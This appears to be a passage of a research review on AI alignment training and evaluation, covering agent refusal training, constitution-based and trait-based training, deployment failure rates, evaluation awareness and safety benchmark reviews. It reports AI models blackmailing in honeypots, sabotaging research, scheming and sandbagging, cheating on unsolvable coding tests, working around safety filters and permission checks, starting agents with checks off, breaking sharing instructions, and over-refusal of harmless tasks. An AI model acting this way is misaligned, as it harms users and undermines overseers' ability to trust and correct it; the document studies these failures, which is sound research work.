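| Qwen3 4B | 86%, 89% | 13%, 23% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4 | 94%, 88% | 43%, 19% | 30.5% |

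Phi-4 was overcautious before MOSAIC, and afterward it refused fewer malicious tasks but far fewer harmless ones. Selectivity, measured as it was for languages by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on malicious ones, rose from 51 to 69 points for Phi-4 and from 61 to 72 for Qwen2.5, but fell from 73 to 66 for Qwen3. A developer who tested MOSAIC on only one of these models could have concluded that it makes agents stricter, more lenient or slightly less discriminating, depending on the model.

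The explicit check seems to matter for Qwen2.5, since a version trained without it refused only 59% of malicious tasks, fewer than before the training. But the check cannot explain Qwen3's results, because Qwen3 almost never used it. Its largest gain was on harmless tasks in another benchmark, where its completion rate rose from 44% to 85%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning. The same training method therefore appears to have worked differently in the two models.

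The researchers also gave the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them. Refusals of malicious tasks rose from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. The initial 0% is hard to accept, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 48.9% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks. Before GPT-5 received the refusal tool, it also had a harm score of only 0.11 on those tasks, compared with 0.68 on the harmless versions, so it was probably declining many of them in ways that the researchers did not count as refusals.

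## Training experiments on principles and character

Training on agent tasks can make agents more careful, but developers cannot write a task for every situation an agent will meet. They can also try to teach a model principles, or a character, that it will apply in situations it has never seen. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a honeypot evaluation. They first investigated why the models had misbehaved, because the right remedy depended on the cause.

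### Three explanations for the blackmail

The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The alignment training had rewarded such conduct by mistake.
2. Training for other abilities, such as coding, had produced it as a side effect.
3. The alignment training had left a gap, which the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

If the third explanation is right, a model should behave better when its expectations from pretraining improve, even if its later training stays the same. To test this, the researchers took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution. They then trained it on a general set of chat transcripts. A comparison model received the same transcripts but no stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots, although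 the stories did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

The main gap in the harmlessness training was a lack of tools, and filling it should also help. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to plain chat exercises. They kept the users' requests the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. A model trained on a mixture that included these exercises still improved faster on the honeypots than one trained only on the plain versions. The gain was small but significant. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

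To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model and checked its behaviour along the way. If the rewards had been teaching the model to misbehave, its behaviour should have got worse. Instead it improved, even in a version that had received no special preparation. The researchers take this as evidence against both explanations, but it bears mainly on the first. The exercises all targeted harmlessness, so the result is only weak evidence about what training on coding or other skills might do.

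The effect of the stories doesn't establish what caused the blackmail either, because stories about well-behaved AIs might counteract a bad tendency wherever it came from. The gap in training was real, and the third explanation is the best supported of the three, but the experiments do not measure how much of the blackmail it accounts for.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

The researchers wanted training cases that resembled the test, so they had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

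The researchers got much better results by changing how Claude wrote the answers. They gave it extra instructions to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. Claude made the same choice in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations and less likely to pass over the unethical option without comment. After training on the new transcripts, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 3% of the time.

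The third dataset looked much less like the test: the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains who should take part in the decision and suggests ways to make approval faster.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
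|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Cases like the test, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision of the answers | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, about 28 times as much data. This is striking because refusal training in chat had not stopped the Claude 4 models from misbehaving as agents, and the advice data was also chat.

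The last row of the table complicates the explanation. Claude was given part of the constitution when it wrote each piece of advice, and it then revised the advice to fit the constitution more closely. Training on unrevised advice barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from having users ask about dilemmas. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

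Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action itself. Data quality could also explain their results. The extra instructions and the revision both made the answers' reasoning more ethical, but may also have made the answers clearer, more consistent or more thorough. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples is not the cause. To separate the effect of reasons from that of general quality, they would have needed equally polished answers that gave no reasons.

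### Passing the test without improving

Training on test-like cases probably improved the honeypot results but not the separate automated audit because the cases all had the same structure. In each case, an AI has a goal, something threatens that goal, and there is an obvious but unethical way to protect it. A model can learn to refuse the unethical option whenever it sees this pattern, without becoming more honest or more willing to accept correction elsewhere. A model trained on advice to users never sees the pattern in that training, so it must be applying something more general when it does well on the honeypots.

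An older version of Anthropic's automated audit supports this reading. The copy of Sonnet 4 trained on advice showed the least misbehaviour overall, ahead of the copies trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

A similar pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which along with Haiku 4.5 is one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on test-like cases. Its blackmail rate was near zero, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on copies of Sonnet 4. It does show a practical danger, since a developer who trains on a test can no longer rely on that test as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one attack,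 where the test covers the whole problem.

### Documents about the constitution

If models fall back on what they learned in pretraining, developers can try to change what models learn at that stage. The researchers had Claude write a large collection of documents about its constitution in the style of ordinary web text, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some documents criticized the constitution, as some would in a real collection. The researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, trained a model on all of this as if it were pretraining data, and then gave it ordinary chat training. With a large collection that emphasized the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

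The 65% is a rate for blackmail alone, while the 22% in the experiments with Sonnet 4 is an average over three tests, so the difference doesn't show that documents work less well than advice. Adding more documents also kept improving the results, up to the largest collection tested, about 350 million tokens.

To compare training on documents with training on chats, the researchers turned each document into a question about Claude's values and an answer with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach them that the assistant invents things. They say they do not fully understand the difference.

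The researchers are also unsure why the stories work. One set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated the AIs' thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers think the attention to psychological health mattered, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They could test this by training another copy of the model on stories about kind and ethical AIs that don't focus on psychological health.

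Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. To some extent, these models had learned about a character called Claude without adopting it.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness exercises, and the models that started out better stayed better. That training rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, so it tested whether the effect fades but not whether it would survive training that works against it.

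### Different values from identical examples

A related experiment shows more directly how documents can change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different model spec, which is a statement of how a model should behave and why. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value of affordable goods, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies to express those preferences. The first step is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the later training on examples.

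The two copies then generalised differently from the same examples. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese examples. In context-mechanism-outcome terms, a model that has already learned a reason for some behaviour (context) interprets examples of the behaviour as instances of that reason (mechanism) and applies the reason to new subjects (outcome).

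Li and colleagues then used the method on agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for example, why fear of being replaced can distort judgement. The training examples were single chat exchanges, but the tests put the model in charge of a company's email, where messages indicated that it might be replaced. They compared their method with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers.

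| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5 32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to deliberative alignment, because the researchers reproduced only its first stage, training on example answers, and left out the reinforcement learning. When they increased the examples to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 trained on examples with written reasoning caught up, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Midtraining reached the same results with 10 to 60 times fewer examples, not counting its 41 million tokens of documents.

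Another of their experiments tested whether the reasons behind rules matter, or only the amount of guidance. The researchers wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one broke them down into detailed subrules. The last two were equally long. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which the model twists its own safety policy to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. These results give some support to the preference for judgement over strict rules in Claude's constitution, but detailed rules also helped, so the choice is less one-sided than the document implies.

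### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI obtained broad improvements without teaching a written set of principles. They wrote conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as law, engineering and health. They rewarded a model for meeting criteria specific to each conversation. In one, warehouse staff want brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes for a visit by important guests. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change and includes a plan in case something goes wrong.

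These conversations made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning data, yet the model outperformed one trained on ordinary data in 44 of 53 other evaluations. A second model, for which the 5% covered only health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming problems that could not be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained without any conversations on health or science, still improved on health evaluations.

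A further control makes it unlikely that the conversations themselves caused the improvements. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, while rewarding the traits improved seven. Kutasov's experiments don't control as cleanly for the content of the training data.

The trained model's improvement doesn't appear to come only from refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. Getting better at recognizing tests might also explain some of the improvement. The trained model still did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations built from real user data, but its average gain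 on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. The smaller gain may reflect evaluation awareness or differences in the tasks.

The traits also held up fairly well against attempts to override them. When the researchers told the models to play a careless medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Instructions to be careful affected both models about equally. In another test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. A broad measure of misalignment worsened by 0.36 in one model and by 0.08 in the trait-trained model. Because the first model had received no reinforcement learning, the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

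Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few shared traits. If so, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between evaluations was about 0.11, above chance but very weak. Some behaviours may share a cause, but a model's score on one evaluation is a poor predictor of its score on another.

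Scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate, is a harder case for any of these methods. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues studied deliberative alignment as a remedy. Jagadeesh's group cites their work as evidence that a model can look aligned while pursuing subversive goals, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The group also ran two of Schoen's tests, and the trait-trained model did better than the comparison model on both, including one on deceptive tool use, which its training had not covered. Part of the improvement came from refusing more often, by 10 percentage points on one test and 16 on the other. Among the cases that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored 0.07 higher on avoiding deceptive tool use.

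### Whether the gains survive other training

*Teaching Claude Why* describes one company's models, training data and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results. The work on model specs used open models from two other companies, but it came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and relied on a similar blackmail test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic, and its results are less encouraging.

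Another experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules for sharing out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. Researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then trained each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what the model learned. When the motives conflicted, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

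The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In one sense, the models learned correctly, since only these 164 examples showed which motive the trainer wanted. But real training data contains mistakes and badly designed rewards, and a principle that 2% of the examples can override offers little protection against them.

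The charter model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often after this change as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its principles would not have noticed it.

Models also did poorly at following rules that the examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing a model following them. This makes it less likely that developers can teach rules they can't demonstrate just by describing them.

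The method of later training also mattered. In a version of Gemma 4, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers then trained on examples, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues' results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that the benefits last through reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with the constitution, while Baines and colleagues used rewards that fitted both motives equally well. Their rules were also fictional, whereas models learn a great deal about honesty and blackmail in pretraining. Documents about a constitution may strengthen these existing ideas, which could be easier than implanting new ones. Most of Baines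 and colleagues' results come from a single training run per condition, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the published ones they could copy. However, they also cite a study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason.

Training aimed at specific tests can improve behavior beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents directly optimized scores on public safety tests, the approach that failed with the honeypots. Yet the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked on several tests at once, which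 may have made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of any one test.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, and the update gives no failure rate to compare with the figures in *Teaching Claude Why*. But Anthropic had been using the methods from that study in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, about a year before the update, so the methods had evidently not solved the problem.

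## Evidence from systems in use

Developers run tests to predict how a model will behave with users, but only records of real use can show whether those predictions were right. Most of the published records come from the developers themselves, who choose what to count and what to release.

### Failure rates in ordinary chat

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, has one of the most detailed counts of misbehaviour in use. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A grader model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 without looking at its record in use. They took real conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer.

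The table gives failures per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misreports or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Writes disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |
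| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Praises or assists extremism | 1 | 1 | 5 |

These rates are not directly comparable with most of the failure rates from tests, which are much higher, because the denominators differ. A refusal test counts only harmful requests, whereas these figures count every answer, including recipes and homework. If 100 of every 100,000 requests sought help with violence, GPT-5.4's 16 failures would be 16% of them, but Williams and colleagues do not report how many such requests there were. Grading errors also matter more at low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would add 10 failures per 100,000, more than the recorded rate for extremism.

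Tests built from prompts that had previously caused failures poorly predicted how failure rates would change in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on those prompts but fell by almost half among real users. For extremism, every model had a 0% failure rate on the prompts, although users did encounter failures. When a rate changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests built from past failures. But replaying conversations predicted GPT-5.4's actual failure rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

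The worst forecast was for the browser misbehaviour, which was 21 times as common in use as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. Differences in the software around a model can therefore make a prediction inaccurate even when the conversations are real.

The count leaves out many of the contexts where tests find the most problems. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, the coding agent Codex, products that other companies build on the models, and conversations with attached files. The results are not broken down by language. The count would also probably miss very rare failures, since a sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure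 that happens once in ten million.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. Alignment training alone cannot explain the weekly variation. Changes in users' requests may not fully explain it either, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods.

### Agents at work inside the companies

Most of the evidence on agents comes from developers' internal use of their own models. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and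 Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task may need hundreds. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of an incident and a task needed 200 completions, about 2% of tasks would include an incident. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, so the true share may be much lower, but a rate per task would be more useful to a customer. The monitoring may also miss incidents. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection when testers asked it to, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

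OpenAI's record for its internal coding agents is similar. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the company monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months. None triggered the highest alert level, meant for conduct such as scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because employees were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately, which is a useful check but covers only failures that a person had noticed.

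OpenAI had more trouble with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's earlier tests had not captured. Previous models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it. In one case, it posted results on a public website after being told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows whole runs instead of single actions.

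OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept a model aligned for longer. This suggests a configuration in which, during a long run (context), the agent remembers an early instruction less well (mechanism) and breaks it (outcome). OpenAI does not report the number of runs or the failure rates before and after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem forgetting explains.

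One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research, though this finding concerns ability more than alignment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during evaluations. Disclosures about cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

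Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens unless the number of runs is also known. Evidence about monitoring is also thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring for machine learning in general, found 45 sources that claimed success in real use without reporting any evaluation. Most were websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

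### Being tested as a context

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In realist terms, the signs of a test are part of the context. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test, its score measures its behaviour under observation, and it may behave worse in use.

Williams and colleagues measured these signs with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read complete exchanges and guess whether each was a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it.

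| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy guessed "test" | at least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| The model reasoned that it was being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about grading or oversight | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

Many of the tests had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In the replayed conversations, all three measured rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

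Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a mathematical limit on how much these signs can matter. A model can respond only to what it receives. If nothing in its input distinguishes a test from real use, it cannot follow one policy in tests and another in use. The limit is

gap ≤ B × √(2I)

The gap is the difference in average harm between tests and use, B is the most harm that one action can do, and I is how much information the input carries about whether the model is being tested or used. The gap is zero when I is zero.

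Suppose half of a model's inputs are tests, and the best possible guesser can tell tests from real use with accuracy q. The failure rates in tests and in use can then differ by at most 2q − 1. If the guesser is right 55% of the time, the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. Based on the figures for GPT-5.2, the separate copy would be right about 97% of the time on an even mix of alignment tests and real use. This allows a gap of about 94 points, so those tests put almost no mathematical limit on how differently the model could behave in use.

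This is a limit rather than a forecast, since a model might recognize every test and still behave the same. A gap between behavior in tests and in real use also doesn't prove that the model recognized the tests, because tests usually contain more harmful requests than ordinary traffic, which raises the failure rate as well as making the tests recognizable. The limit also holds only if the same action counts as equally harmful in both settings, even though an email sent in a simulation, for example, reaches nobody.

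Santos-Grueiro also tried to train small Qwen and Llama models to ignore such cues. The experiments used constructed cases, such as a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives a certain year. The training could suppress the bad behaviour, but not always as the theory suggests. In one case, a classifier could no longer detect the cue in the model's internal activity, yet the bad behaviour continued until the researchers applied much stronger training. In the insecure-code case, the behaviour stopped while the cue was still detectable. None of the models had learned to recognize safety tests on their own.

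### Estimates of the effect on behaviour

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected published results. OpenAI cites tests of its own o3 and of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases resembling its tests. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 openly discussed being tested much more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour were only modest. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested but did not always mention it, so counting only written mentions will miss some cases.

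Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by weakening the internal activity that represents being tested and running the test again. For Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, states that the model cooperated more with misuse after the change, but that deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than the unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

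These experiments are the most direct evidence available, and they suggest that awareness of being tested makes some models look safer than they are but does not explain most of their good behaviour. The increase in misuse would overstate the effect of awareness if the change also made the model less cautious in general, and would understate it if the model also represents being tested in ways the researchers did not find.

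Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audit and scored how far awareness of a test influenced what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to connect awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the published results give little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A model might refuse a request because it suspects a test, or take a reckless step because it thinks the situation isn't real.

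### How users change the outcome

When a model is in use, a person usually decides what to do with its answer, so realist evaluation applies in its original form. In Dalkin and colleagues' terms, the model's answer is the resource, the workplace is the context, and the staff's reasoning leads to the outcome.

The same model can therefore do different amounts of harm in two offices. Suppose a hiring tool ranks an unsuitable applicant first for 10 of every 100 jobs. Staff who have time to read the applications might catch eight of these errors, while staff under pressure might catch two. With the same error rate, the second office would make four times as many bad hires. More alignment training might reduce the errors in both offices, but staff in the second would still have less time to catch those that remain.

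Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that standard benchmarks miss such effects because they measure a system's immediate output, not what people do with it afterward. Two proposals from 2026 would collect the missing evidence.

The first is context specification, which *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* presents as a step to complete before choosing any test. Evaluators ask managers, staff and the people affected what matters to them, then turn the answers into things they can observe. In the paper's example, an imaginary rail operator uses AI to rank applicants for control-room jobs. The evaluators suspect that busy staff will rely too much on the ranking and that a chatbot's summary will influence their view of an applicant. They therefore need to know how often staff overrule the ranking, whether anyone records the overrides,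 and whether staff read the summary before the application, none of which a computer test of the ranking system could show.

The method has no results from real deployments yet. It also depends on accurate internal documents and on people with the skills to run the process. According to the paper, many organizations lack both.

The second proposal is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) names realist evaluation as one of FRAME's foundations. FRAME plans to have large panels of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used, corrected or abandoned them. It would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks, and differences between the two would show what the tests without people had missed. FRAME would then publish indicators such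 as rework, over-reliance and success across languages.

Schwartz and Waters cite a field study in which workers using generative AI took on more tasks and worked more intensely instead of saving time. They hope to collect results like this on a larger scale. Their own paper describes a plan, reports no trials, and leaves the exact formulas for the indicators to later work.

FRAME would also face a human version of evaluation awareness. Its participants would know they were in a study and would work on simulated tasks rather than in their own workplaces. A nurse on a panel might check an AI system's advice carefully, then accept the same advice without checking it at the end of a night shift with patients waiting. To find out whether participants behave differently at work, FRAME would have to compare some of its panels with observations of people doing their jobs.

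## Combining the studies in a realist synthesis

Studies of languages, tools and training methods often propose similar mechanisms, and a realist synthesis can test these explanations against one another. However, eight searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no realist synthesis of alignment training. The closest match was *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which reviews theories about the use of AI in pathology. It holds that technology has effects only through how people choose to use it, so it does not address what training does to a model. The FRAME project that Schwartz and Waters describe also studies people using AI. Reviews of alignment itself use other methods. Two from 2026 cover languages and agents, the contexts with the most evidence.

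### Two existing reviews

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, searched three academic databases and found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left about 1,300, and a program that checked dates and keywords cut these to 242. Claude Sonnet then selected 70, of which the researchers kept 50. They report that none of the papers Claude rejected would have been useful, but they don't describe a similar check of the more than 1,000 records the program removed.

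They conclude that alignment training designed for English does not carry over reliably to other languages. They argue that models see too little text in these languages during pretraining to represent them well, which limits what later training can achieve, and that poor tests hide the problem. They call it impossible to recover good representations after pretraining, yet they also cite work by Liang and colleagues, who made models safer in low-resource languages by editing a small share of the models' parameters, without further pretraining.

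An earlier review, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, examined nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even well-resourced languages other than English received little attention. Studies of English also documented their language coverage poorly, so a realist reviewer would often lack a basic fact about the context.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks, found by repeatedly searching four sources and following references to and from three well-known papers. Of these, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour, so their scores could not distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything. None was designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when researchers describe the same situation in different ways, and none systematically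 varied language or culture.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm gives an agent malicious tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant a stranger's instructions in the material it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. To measure how far the four rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. For the 11 models with complete results, W was only 0.10, and the researchers conclude that a model's apparent safety depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

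That conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The InjecAgent results barely differed between the 11 models, since ten had no failures and Grok 4.20 failed in about one case in 50. Strangely, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that these capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones, but if that were true, the models should have failed on InjecAgent too.

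Alternatively, the AgentDojo scores may be backwards. The researchers calculated the failure rate as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score, which would be wrong if a high score meant the attack succeeded. They point out that models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. Reversing them would roughly triple W and make Grok the worst of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Someone would need to check the scoring code before attributing the disagreement to the models.

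### What a realist review would add

The RAMESES Project's *Quality Standards for Realist Synthesis* (2014) grade each part of a review's method from inadequate to excellent. Neither review is presented as realist, so low grades would not make them bad reviews of their own kind. Grading them would still help identify what they leave unexplained.

| Requirement | Lemofouet and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
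|---|---|---|
| Programme theory | A causal explanation appears in the discussion, after the analysis | A theory of why benchmarks disagree, but none of why training works or fails |
| Search | One set of searches with fixed filters | Repeated searches, plus references followed in both directions |
| Relevance | Studies had to cover safety in multilingual or low-resource settings | Benchmarks had to test the safety of agents that can act |
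| Contrary cases | Reported but not used to revise the explanation | Central to the analysis, but with several possible causes |
| Theory testing | No test of rival explanations | A test of whether rankings agree, which does not isolate the reason |

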